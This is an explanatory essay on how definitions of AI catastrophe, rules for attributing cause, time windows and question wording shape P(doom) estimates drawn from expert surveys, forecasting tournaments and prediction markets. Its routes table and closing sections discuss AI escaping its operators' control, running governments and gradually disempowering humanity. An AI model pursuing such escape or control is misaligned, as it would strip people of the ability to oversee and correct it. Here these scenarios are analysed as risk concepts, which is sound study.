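# How definitions of AI catastrophe and rules for assigning cause change risk estimates

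## What a question about AI catastrophe contains

"P(doom)" is shorthand for the probability that artificial intelligence brings about a disaster for humanity as a whole. It is an elicited probability, meaning a number that a person or group states when asked, rather than one calculated from how often the event has happened before. According to *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026), the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put it at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, who founded the company AMI Labs, thinks doom much less likely than nuclear holocaust. People who use the term may mean extinction (the death of all humans), permanent disempowerment (humanity's lasting loss of control over its own future) or the collapse of civilization. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that they also have no standard method for arriving at a figure. So two people's numbers can differ because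 they expect different things to happen or because they have answered different questions. Evidence about AI can narrow a difference in expectations, but it can't do much about a difference in what people mean by "doom".

### The figures of September 2026

The term spread beyond specialists in the second week of September 2026. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at the AI companies OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Coxon gave no percentage. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected these posts and others, including one by Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who shared the alarm but had no number for "literal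 extinction". Coxon's resignation post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

Hubinger's sentence specified an outcome (everyone dies), a cause (AI) and a deadline (roughly September 2036). CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) left the deadline out of its headline. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) made it about six years earlier, and so did Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, a few lines after quoting the post correctly. Perhaps both combined Hubinger's percentage with Coxon's "end of the decade". If the risk were the same every year, 10% over ten years would be only about 4.4% by the end of 2030, and less if the risk grows as AI improves.

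The outcome also changed as experts' statements were repeated. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quoted Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, on "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", which people could survive. A year earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". His words, as quoted in Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), include neither a death toll nor a date. By September 2026 that 25% was appearing beside Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20% for extinction, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) restated it as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. The interviewer had asked Amodei for a p(doom), which Axios explained as the chance that AI destroys humanity, so the slip is understandable,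 though less so for an institute that writes forecasting questions professionally.

### Six parts of the question

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a probability of extinction can be informative when its time horizon, assumptions about deployment, evidence and endpoint are clear. Comparing one person's estimate with another's requires specifying the outcome and its severity, the causal phrase that links it to AI, the time horizon, the conditions assumed, the answer format, and the person or rule that determines whether the event has happened.

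Changing only the severity of the outcome can move an answer from unlikely to likely. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing group of AI experts and other forecasters. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the institute's report, gives the median expert's probability of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 as 62%. The experts' figure was 2% for an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population by the same year. These figures are consistent because the outcomes differ in severity, but estimates are harder to compare when the outcome is vague. Samuel Marks wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", and Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asked which outcomes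 those would be. In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, an informal poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, about 80% of 21 respondents did not count disempowerment as doom, although much of the literature does. The poll is too small to tell us much about people in general, but it shows that even readers of one website can't assume they share a definition.

The causal phrase is easier to overlook. The Institute's automated forecasts, described below, concern a catastrophe of which AI is "the proximate cause". A long-running question on the forecasting platform Metaculus uses the phrase "due to an artificial intelligence failure-mode". If a terrorist group designs a pathogen with the help of a chatbot that works exactly as built, it is unclear whether either phrase covers the deaths.

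Risk estimates depend on the time horizon because more can happen in a longer period. The LEAP experts put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. Estimates also depend on the unit of exposure. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the same AI system can look safe or dangerous depending on whether the event is harm in a single interaction or harm in any interaction during a year. In a hypothetical case where each conversation has a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harm over a million independent conversations is 63%.

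Some questions also ask for a probability under a stated condition. LEAP's median expert gave a 1% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 5% if it is rapid. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at a Harvard talk whose organizers took a question from a well-known survey of AI researchers and told the audience to assume that AI development proceeds largely unimpeded. Someone who expects governments to intervene could give a high probability under that assumption and a low one without it. Christiano's warning that month, which gave no probability that anyone would build superintelligence, was also conditional: "If we build superintelligence without more robust alignment", people will permanently lose control of it.

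The Harvard survey also changed the answer format. The researchers could type in any number, while the audience chose from ranges. The answer format can change the estimates people report even when the event is the same.

The last part of a question is who settles it and by what rule. LEAP's forecasters also estimated the chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On June 12, 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. Many newspaper readers would have called that a restriction on AI, but it did not count because the models were already out and the resolution criteria (the written rules for settling a forecasting question) required a restriction on release. Extinction poses a more basic problem, since no one would be left to settle the question if it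 happened. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's remedy for vague forecasts was to fix an objective measure, set a deadline and wait, which Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, calls "not wholly satisfactory" when the forecast is that everyone dies.

### Splitting the probability in two

Much of this fits into one line:

P(AI catastrophe) = P(event of severity *s* by date *T*) × P(the event is assigned to AI under rule *R*, given the event)

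The equation is the definition of conditional probability, so it holds whatever anyone believes about AI. It separates two estimates, how likely the deaths are from any cause and how likely they are to be attributed to AI if they occur. The rule *R* appears only in the second factor.

Suppose Maria and Jonas assign the same probabilities to everything that might happen between now and 2100. Both give a 20% chance to a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, and they divide that 20% in the same way among four routes, assumed for simplicity to be mutually exclusive. The numbers are invented.

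| Route to the catastrophe | Chance by 2100 | Maria counts it as AI's | Jonas counts it as AI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system escapes its operators' control and kills people | 2% | yes | yes |
| Terrorists release a pathogen they could not have designed without AI | 4% | no | yes |
| A war breaks out over factories that make AI chips | 6% | no | yes |
| AI plays no part | 8% | no | no |
| Total assigned to AI | | 2% | 12% |

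Maria attributes a catastrophe to AI only if an AI system itself does the killing, against its operators' wishes. Jonas attributes it to AI if it would not have happened without AI. For Maria the second factor is 2/20, or 10%, so her answer is 0.20 × 0.10 = 2%. For Jonas it is 12/20, or 60%, so his answer is 0.20 × 0.60 = 12%. The sixfold difference comes entirely from their rules, so no discovery about AI could close it, although a journalist who printed both answers would report a disagreement between an optimist and a pessimist.

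People with different beliefs can also give the same number. A third person who uses Jonas's rule but thinks the world is far safer, with a 4% chance of catastrophe and AI involved in half of those cases, also says 2%. That matches Maria's estimate, though the two disagree about nearly everything behind it. A commenter on the online essay *Stop talking about p(doom)* imagines a similar confusion about which outcomes count. Alice says 90%, meaning disempowerment. Bob says 5%, meaning that AI kills everyone, though he privately considers disempowerment 95% likely. Alice wrongly concludes that Bob is an optimist.

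Real forecasts can be broken down in the same way. Under rapid AI progress, the median LEAP expert gave 15% for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and 10% for an AI-related one. The Institute also calculated AI's share of the risk for each respondent. The median share was 67% under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress. Forecasters with high shares argued that AI is becoming so involved in every path to disaster that it is hard to imagine a disaster without it, while those with low shares treated the main non-AI dangers as risks in their own right. Their disagreement seems at least partly like the one between Maria and Jonas.

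The formula can also help locate a disagreement. In September 2026 the Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard on which four leading language models forecast catastrophes. Their median forecast for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 was 6%, three times the experts' 2% on a similar question. For a catastrophe from any cause, the models' forecast was 8.5%, about twice the experts' 4.2%. Dividing the first forecast by the second puts AI's share of the risk at about 71% for the models and 48% for the experts, a ratio of about 1.5. The larger part of the gap therefore comes from different estimates of total risk, though this is only a rough comparison because dividing one median by another may not give a share that any forecaster believes. The formula also doesn't show why the shares differ. AI's share depends on both the rule for assigning cause and the routes to catastrophe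 a forecaster thinks likely, and we can hold the routes fixed only in an invented example.

One question in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* covers only the second factor, which is whether a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be due to an AI failure-mode. In June 2026, the forecast from 468 forecasters was 25%. In a Metaculus snapshot from about October 2024, it was 37%, and the forecast chance that the population would fall by at least a tenth within some five-year period before 2100 was 30%. Multiplying the two older figures gives 11%. That product is unreliable, for reasons that commenters raised under *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a forum post about the series. Different people answer each question, and more than one catastrophe can happen before 2100, such as a nuclear war in 2030 and an engineered plague in 2060. A precise question has to specify whether it concerns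 the first such event or any of them.

### Nested events and framing effects

The probabilities of some outcomes must follow a fixed order. Extinction cannot be more probable than the death of at least 10% of humans, because if every human dies, at least 10% have died. Similarly, an outcome cannot be more probable by 2030 than by 2050, because anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050. This ordering holds only when everything else in the two questions matches, including the causal rule and the assumed conditions. Other outcomes have no fixed order because either can happen without the other. For example, humanity could lose control of its future without mass death, or lose a tenth of its people and stay in charge, so logic alone can't determine which is more probable.

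Extinction is nested within the broader event of at least a tenth of humanity dying, so its probability can't be higher. Someone who gives 3% for extinction and 8% for the broader event is consistent, and the 5-point difference is their estimate for catastrophes that kill at least a tenth of humanity but leave survivors. Reversing the two figures would be an error however dangerous AI is.

A framing effect is a change in answers when the wording or format changes but the event does not. "At least 10% of people die" and "no more than 90% of people survive" describe the same futures, so a gap between the answers can only come from the wording. Two wordings ask different questions if some possible course of history would count as a yes under one and a no under the other, and the answers may then differ too. If no such history exists, a systematic gap is a framing effect. This test is harder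 to apply to causal phrases, because two readers may disagree about whether an event could be "caused by" AI without being "due to" AI.

### Comparing the answers

Comparing answers from separate surveys is a poor way to learn how a question's wording affects them, because the surveys can differ in more than wording. The Harvard survey and the survey of AI researchers differed in the assumption about unimpeded development, the answer format, and the respondents, since the Harvard survey questioned people who came to a talk on extinction. Any of these differences could explain a gap between the two results.

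Randomly assigning people from one pool to different wordings removes most of the problem. Apart from chance, the groups will then be alike in age, profession, pessimism and every other trait, including those nobody thought to measure. Any difference between their answers reflects the wording plus chance, and the surveyor can calculate the size of the chance part. Asking each person both versions is a good check on whether their answers are consistent, but the second answer tends to shift toward the first.

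The difference due to chance is large on this subject because individual answers vary so much. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports the answers of 1,321 AI researchers to a question about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The standard deviation of their answers was 23 percentage points. With that spread, the difference between the means of two random groups of 650 people would have a margin of error of about 2.5 points. With groups of 100, the margin would be over 6 points, which is larger than many people's entire estimate.

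The researchers' answers also show why the choice of average matters. Their median answer, with half of the respondents on either side, was 5%, but their mean was 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, and this long tail of high answers raises the mean but not the median. For example, the invented answers 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 72% have a median of 5% and a mean of 20%. If the highest answer were 97% instead, the mean would rise to 25% and the median would still be 5%.

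The median and the mean suit different purposes. The median describes a typical respondent, while the mean also reflects how high the worried minority's estimates are, though a few careless answers can distort it. Kauk put the same question to 241 language models, whose answers had a median of 10.0% and a mean of 10.2%. The models' median was twice the researchers' median, but their mean was 6 points below the researchers' mean. Similarly, in an experiment on wording, a phrase that frightens only the people who were already giving high estimates can raise the mean by several points without changing the median.

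## How many deaths count as a catastrophe

A forecaster's views on severity form a curve. For a number of deaths *d* and a deadline *T*, let

S(*d*) = P(AI causes at least one event that kills *d* people or more by *T*)

Each death threshold *d* gives one point on the curve S(*d*), the probability that AI causes a disaster with at least *d* deaths. Any disaster that kills at least a million people also kills at least a thousand, so S(*d*) can't rise as *d* grows. How fast it falls depends on what the forecaster believes about disasters. S(1,000,000) divided by S(1,000) is the probability that AI causes a disaster with at least a million deaths, given that it causes one with at least a thousand.

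Manifold, a site where people bet mostly play money on future events, has markets at eight points on this curve, all under the same rules. The AI must be the main cause, and deaths from unrelated disasters don't add up. These were the prices in April 2025, as they appeared beside *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?*

| Deaths in one AI disaster before 2040 | Market probability | Share of the row above |
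|---|---|---|
| At least 100 | 78% | |
| At least 1,000 | 60% | 77% |
| At least 10,000 | 36% | 60% |
| At least 100,000 | 29% | 81% |
| At least 1 million | 25% | 86% |
| At least 10 million | 18% | 72% |
| At least 100 million | 16% | 89% |
| At least 1 billion | 7% | 44% |

The death toll rises ten-million-fold from top to bottom, while the probability falls by a factor of 11. These prices imply that if AI kills 100,000 people in one disaster, it will more likely than not kill 100 million in one. Only nine people had traded in the ten-million market, so this pattern is weak evidence at best. In a similar Manifold series with a 2029 deadline, 10,000 deaths stood at 56% and 1,000 deaths at 55%, which is impossible because any disaster that reaches the higher toll also reaches the lower one. *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a forum post comparing such forecasts, attributes this to thin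 trading.

Forecasters who use the same death threshold can still give very different estimates. Around 2024, the forecasting group Samotsvety asked its members for the chance that AI would directly kill more than a million people in any one of the next ten years. Six members gave estimates of 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%, which the group combined into about 10%. One member's notes put the chance of superintelligence within the decade at 40%, and the chance of a million deaths at 70% if it arrives and 20% if it doesn't. Together these give a 40% chance of a million deaths, including deaths in wars fought with AI.

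### The 2022 tournament

The best-documented forecasts of the most severe outcomes come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts) and experts on AI and other threats to humanity. They refined their forecasts in teams and wrote out their reasons, with prizes for good ones. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humans within five years, and counted any fall in the population below 5,000 as extinction. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, gives median forecasts for 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

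| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (over 10% die) | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction (under 5,000 left) | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

For 2100, the superforecasters' estimate for catastrophe is 5.6 times their estimate for extinction, and the experts' is 4 times theirs. The experts' estimate is 5.6 times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and about 8 times for extinction. The choice of threshold therefore changes the estimate nearly as much as the choice of whom to ask. A journalist who compared the experts' 3% for extinction with the superforecasters' 2.13% for catastrophe would report that the two groups nearly agree, even though the experts' estimates are more than five times as high on both questions.

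The superforecasters' curve is also much steeper at early dates. Dividing the probability of extinction by the probability of catastrophe gives a rough chance that an AI catastrophe would cause extinction. For the superforecasters, this is 1% by 2030, 4% by 2050 and 18% by 2100. For the experts, it is 6%, 22% and 25%. These are ratios of medians, and the smallest figures deserve little trust, since the tournament team found in a separate experiment that the public's answers about tiny risks depend heavily on the format of the question. Still, the superforecasters seem to have thought that an AI catastrophe by 2030 would almost certainly leave survivors.

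Participants who doubted that AI would cause extinction argued that millions of people live in remote places, and that an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill them. Others imagined AI systems that use up resources people need or make the Earth uninhabitable, for instance by cooling it, which would threaten people in remote places too.

The threshold even changes which danger ranks first. The superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, almost twice their figure for AI. They gave nuclear weapons a 0.074% chance of causing extinction, about a fifth of their figure for AI. A government that wants to prevent the death of a tenth of humanity and a philanthropist who wants to prevent extinction could reasonably fund work on different problems based on the same forecasts.

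Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, so the organizers rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring. The top-scoring fifth of AI experts gave 3% for catastrophe and 0.24% for extinction by 2100, far below the other experts. The top fifth of superforecasters gave 1.82% and 0.088%. In both groups, the top scorers' estimates were lower and fell more steeply from catastrophe to extinction. But the top fifth of experts was only five people. The superforecasters also owed their higher scores to knowing what other superforecasters thought, which may just mean that they talk to each other a lot.

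Recruitment also affects the estimates. In a discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, a reader quotes the tournament report's finding that about 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that has long treated AI as a leading threat. Another reader notes that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. In 2026, the institute's LEAP panel was asked about an AI-related catastrophe by 2100, with the same 10% threshold and five-year window. The median expert put the chance at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The tournament's AI experts had said 12%, but the two groups may be mostly different people, so the lower figures don't show that experts have become less worried.

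Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of argument. Both sides had the same definitions throughout, so most of their disagreement must be about the world or how to reason about it.

### Checking the forecasters

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. Across three language-model benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. For an AI gold medal at the Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 2.3% for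 superforecasters and 8.6% for experts.

These results are weak grounds for giving the experts' 12% more weight. The experts did worse than superforecasters on some climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median expert had expected $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both did no better than a simple forecast that nothing would change. The Institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their views of long-term risk.

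The underestimate may still matter in another way, because participants who expected slower progress could also have expected less risk. They fixed their forecasts on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In a follow-up survey, the organizers told participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AI that can fully substitute for human labor, or that transforms the world as much) arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, which Hadshar describes as a more than fourfold increase in AI risk. However, the follow-up question asked about "human extinction" without specifying AI as the cause, and the superforecasters' median for extinction from any cause was already 1% in the main tournament. Some or all of the increase could therefore come from the change in wording.

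### Deaths or dollars

Questions about smaller disasters usually count financial damage as well as deaths. In about October 2025, two Metaculus questions on AI malfunctions before 2032 appeared beside an older question about AI cyberattacks on infrastructure (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023). Forecasters gave an 80% chance of a malfunction that causes at least 100 deaths "and/or" $1 billion in damage, and a 40% chance of one that causes at least 1,000 deaths and/or $200 billion in damage. Both questions require the AI to behave unexpectedly and exclude disasters that a person ordered it to cause.

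The harder question sets the death threshold ten times higher and the damage threshold 200 times higher, and its forecast probability is half that of the easier one. The two forecasts alone can't show how much each change contributed to the difference. The groups of forecasters also differed in size, with 141 on the easier question and 41 on the harder one. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* recorded an earlier forecast of 25% on the harder question, when the easier one was already at 80%.

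The word "or" can only widen an event:

P(deaths or damage) = P(deaths) + P(damage) − P(both)

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to an AI malfunction that kills at least 100 people, a 30% chance to one that causes at least $1 billion of damage, and a 5% chance to one that does both. Assuming there is at most one malfunction on this scale, the chance of one that meets at least one of these thresholds is 35%, and 25 percentage points of that come from malfunctions that kill fewer than 100 people. Quoting the 35% as the chance that an AI malfunction kills at least 100 people would more than triple the forecaster's estimate.

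How many events the damage clause adds to the definition depends on how easy it is to meet compared with the death clause. Dividing the dollar threshold by the death threshold shows roughly how much damage the definition treats as equivalent to one death.

| Definition | Deaths | Damage | Dollars per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, major harm event | 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion |
| Metaculus, larger malfunction | 1,000 | $200 billion | $200 million |
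| Metaculus, smaller malfunction | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Delphi study, catastrophic outcome | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |

The table's last row comes from a survey in which researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk between 2025 and 2030. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and see the group's earlier answers. According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. The tournament's estimate for an AI catastrophe by 2030 was much lower, at 0.35%. But *New paper prioritizing risks from AI* explains that the survey counted an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or had "civilizational-scale intangible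 impacts", so a large enough financial loss qualified even if nobody died.

LEAP's major harm event also uses a $100 billion threshold, but here the death clause will usually be easier to meet, because it requires only 50 deaths, and one crash of a mid-sized airliner can kill that many people. The superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave such an event a 70% chance by 2050, compared with 62% from the experts and 35% from the public. Superforecasters are usually skeptical about AI catastrophe, but evidently not about accidents of this size. Forecasters on the panel most often expected the harm to come from errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks. Some also expected early disasters to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity, so they could consistently give 50 deaths a high chance and 800 million a very low one.

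Damage clauses also need a rule for what counts as damage. A commenter on *Probability of AI-caused disaster* asked whether the launch of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model whose success wiped about $1 trillion off technology stocks, would qualify. Some Manifold questions exclude falls in share prices, and others leave the decision to the question's writer. An expert panelist quoted in PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* objected to a $1 million harm threshold for a similar reason. If 200 graphic designers who earned $50,000 each lose a year's work to AI, the damage is already $10 million, even if everyone else is better off. At the same salary, two million people losing a year's work would make a $100 billion catastrophe. It is debatable whether that should count, but it is very different from what most people picture when they hear "catastrophe". Some recent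 AI laws also combine deaths and dollars.

### Slow disasters

A time window narrows what counts as a catastrophe. The tournament counted only deaths within five years, which is why it had no question on climate change as a cause of catastrophe. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten quotes the organizers' explanation that the effects "would be too slow-moving to meet our 'catastrophic' threshold". The same window would exclude a slow AI disaster. If the population shrank by 2% a year for thirty years, it would fall by 45% in total but by less than 10% in any five-year period. Extinction by 2100 would still count, because going from about eight billion people to 5,000 in the time left would require an average fall of more than 17% a year.

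Definitions with shorter time windows exclude more disasters. Samotsvety's threshold of a million deaths in a single year would leave out the Rwandan genocide of 1994, which killed about 800,000 people in 100 days. One of the group's forecasters mentions the World Health Organization's projection of 250,000 extra deaths a year from climate change by 2050. Deaths at that rate reach a million every four years but never meet the threshold. A Manifold question, *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage*, has a three-day window, so it would not count a faulty medical system that killed thousands of patients over several months. The 2040 markets would count those deaths, because they add up all the harm caused by the same fault.

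Definitions also differ in whether they count deaths or the fall in population. Metaculus' catastrophe question requires the population to fall by 10% within five years, so births offset deaths. World population currently grows by roughly 70 million a year. If a disaster killed 850 million people, slightly over a tenth of humanity, evenly over five years while births and ordinary deaths continued as now, the population would end about 500 million lower, a fall of around 6%. That would count as a catastrophe under the tournament's definition but not under Metaculus'. If the same number died within a month, the disaster would count under both.

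### From a tenth of humanity to extinction

The Ragnarök series on Metaculus covers severe catastrophes in steps. The first question, by Tamay (2018), is whether the population will fall by a tenth within five years. The second is whether the cause will be an AI "failure-mode", meaning a catastrophe "resulting principally from the deployment of some artificial intelligence system(s)". The third is whether an AI catastrophe will go on to reduce the population by 95% or more. A 95% fall would leave about 400 million people, and on a separate Metaculus question, forecasters estimate the chance that humans go extinct within 20 years of the population falling below that number.

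Multiplying the answers gives an indirect estimate of the probability of extinction, which we can compare with the direct forecast in lbiii's *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?* (2024).

| Step | October 2024 | About early 2025 | August–October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population falls by 10% | 30% | 33% | 33% |
| Due to an AI failure-mode | 37% | 40% | 27% |
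| Population falls by 95% | 68% | 50% | 22% |
| Product: AI causes a 95% fall | 7.5% | 6.6% | 2.0% |
| Extinction after a fall below 400 million | 30% | | 22% |
| Product: extinction through AI | 2.3% | | 0.4% |
| Direct forecast, under 5,000 people | | 2% | 2% |

Metaculus looked consistent in 2024, when the chain gave 2.3% and the direct forecast was 2%. A year later the chain gave 0.4%, while the direct forecast was still 2%. Most of the change came from the 95% question, where the forecast fell from 68% to 22%. It isn't clear from the published figures whether forecasters changed their minds or different people were forecasting. Either way, the agreement in 2024 may have been a coincidence.

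Mixing forecasts from different dates makes the estimates even less reliable. Combining the newest available failure-mode forecast, 25% from June 2026, with the other figures from 2024 would give 5.1% for a 95% fall, which neither year's forecasts support. Even within October 2024, another Metaculus snapshot has the failure-mode forecast at 35% instead of 37%, though that only lowers the final 2.3% to 2.1%. The last column of the table also mixes dates slightly, because its 22% for a 95% fall is from August and its other figures are from October.

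Different groups of people answered these questions. By October 2024, 226 people had answered the 95% question, and 38 had answered whether extinction would occur within 20 years of the human population falling below 400 million. A year later, 76 people had made the direct forecast. Changing the group can shift the median considerably, even when the question is the same. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among all superforecasters and 0.225% among those who took the follow-up survey.

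Multiplying medians to get 6.6% also hides how much individual forecasters disagree. In early 2025 the middle half of forecasters gave probabilities from 14% to 52% for the 10% fall, 15% to 75% for the failure mode and 15% to 87.5% for the 95% fall. A forecaster at the bottom of all three ranges would give AI a 0.3% chance of causing a 95% fall, and one at the top of all three would give it a 34% chance.

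The questions are also worded differently. The 400-million question covers a collapse from any cause, such as a nuclear war whose survivors could start to rebuild. Survivors would presumably have a worse chance if an AI system were still trying to kill them, so the chain probably understates extinction through AI. The direct question has a looser causal rule. It requires only that the fall would have been impossible or extremely unlikely without AI's substantial involvement in the preceding year, so it can include disasters in which AI is not the principal cause. Both differences would push the direct forecast above the chain, as in the 2025 figures, but the forecasts don't show how much of the gap comes from wording rather than the changing crowd.

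Another comparison suggests that forecasts depend on who makes them. In October 2025, the forecast on jzima's *Human extinction by 2100* (2017), which covers every cause, was 1%. The forecast that AI alone would reduce humanity to under 5,000 people was 2%. Both can be right only if the survivors of such a collapse would last until 2100 at least half the time. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* cites a review in which the median estimate of the smallest viable population, across many species, was 4,169. It seems likelier that people with different views answered the two questions.

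Betting also distorts risk estimates, most strongly for extinction. Traders can collect on a bet that a disaster will kill 100 people, but nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct, so traders have a reason to bet against extinction whatever they believe. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to avoid this problem with a Manifold market that closes years before the extinction date it concerns and lets traders profit from changes in the price. That market gave a 13% chance of AI wiping out humanity before 2030, while an ordinary market on the same outcome gave 5%. The incentive could explain the gap, but so could the participation of Yudkowsky's followers, who are more worried than most people and more likely to have found his market.

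## Extinction, disempowerment and other outcomes

Death tolls don't capture every outcome that people call doom. If AI systems came to run the world while everyone lived out a normal life, the event would fall below any death threshold. A question about "extinction or disempowerment" includes that future, and its probability has two parts:

P(extinction or disempowerment) = P(extinction) + P(disempowerment without extinction)

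Adding disempowerment to a question about extinction can't lower a consistent forecaster's answer, because the broader question still counts every extinction outcome. How much the answer rises depends on whether the forecaster expects people to survive a loss of control. It would barely change for someone who thinks an AI in charge would kill everyone, but it may more than double for someone who thinks the AI would mostly ignore people. The increase also depends on what the forecaster counts as a loss of control, which is harder to define than extinction.

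### Definitions of existential catastrophe

*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) compares the definitions that philosophers have proposed. Nick Bostrom's 2013 definition covers the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth and the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential" for a desirable future. In 2020 Toby Ord shortened this to "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", since extinction also destroys that potential. Greaves considers the two definitions essentially equivalent.

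Both definitions rely on the word "potential". If it means the best future that is still possible, the definitions exclude the kind of event they should cover, as an example from Greaves shows. A totalitarian regime takes over the world and has a 99% chance of lasting until humanity dies out. The best future is still possible because there is a 1% chance of overthrowing the regime, so on this reading humanity's potential hasn't fallen at all.

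Greaves therefore prefers to measure the loss in expected value, the average value of all possible futures weighted by their probabilities. Slightly simplified, an event *C* is an existential catastrophe if

E(V) − E(V if *C*) > α × [E(V) − E(V if *X*)]

Here V is the value of the future, *X* is the immediate and painless extinction of humanity, and α is a large fraction. So *C* must destroy most of the expected value that immediate extinction would destroy. Greaves suggests that α could reasonably be 90% or 50%. Suppose the future is worth 100 units on average, extinction would leave it worth 0, and a lasting dictatorship under which life is tolerable would leave it worth 30. The dictatorship would destroy 70% of the value, so it would be an existential catastrophe if α is 50% but not if α is 90%.

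A probability of existential catastrophe therefore combines a forecast with a value judgment. Two people with the same forecast can give different probabilities because one of them values life under the dictatorship more than the other does.

Human extinction would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe in this sense. Greaves argues that if another kind of being, including an artificial one, replaced *Homo sapiens*, this need not be a catastrophe as long as the successors were intelligent and sentient. A forecaster who expects such successors to flourish could consistently give 20% for the death of all humans and 5% for existential catastrophe. Most people would expect the second number to be higher, because they assume that existential catastrophe, which sounds broader, must include extinction.

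### Survival without control

Suppose AI systems run the economy and every government, and people live long, healthy lives but have no say in what happens. Humanity is disempowered by definition, but people disagree about whether this is also a catastrophe. In one online exchange, a commenter thought it would be a good outcome if humans got the solar system and AI got the rest of the reachable universe. Another replied that this was clearly an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, since humanity would be left with one star out of billions of galaxies. The second commenter suspected that some optimists who give a 10–20% chance of doom would have to give 90% or more under that definition.

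Greaves lists a permanent human dictatorship as a standard example of existential catastrophe, provided that most people live badly under it. But it is unclear whether humanity has lost control of its future if a few people still control it. It is just as hard to classify a deliberate handover to AI successors that share people's values. Some would say humanity had lost control, while others would say it had exercised control by choosing its successors.

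*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without choosing to and without any AI system seizing it. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because people vote and decide what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work. Payments for labor make up about 60% of US GDP. If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, companies that insist on close human oversight will lose out to companies that don't. Governments funded by taxes on AI profits will have less reason to care what citizens want. Companies can then use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion, which makes the change harder to reverse.

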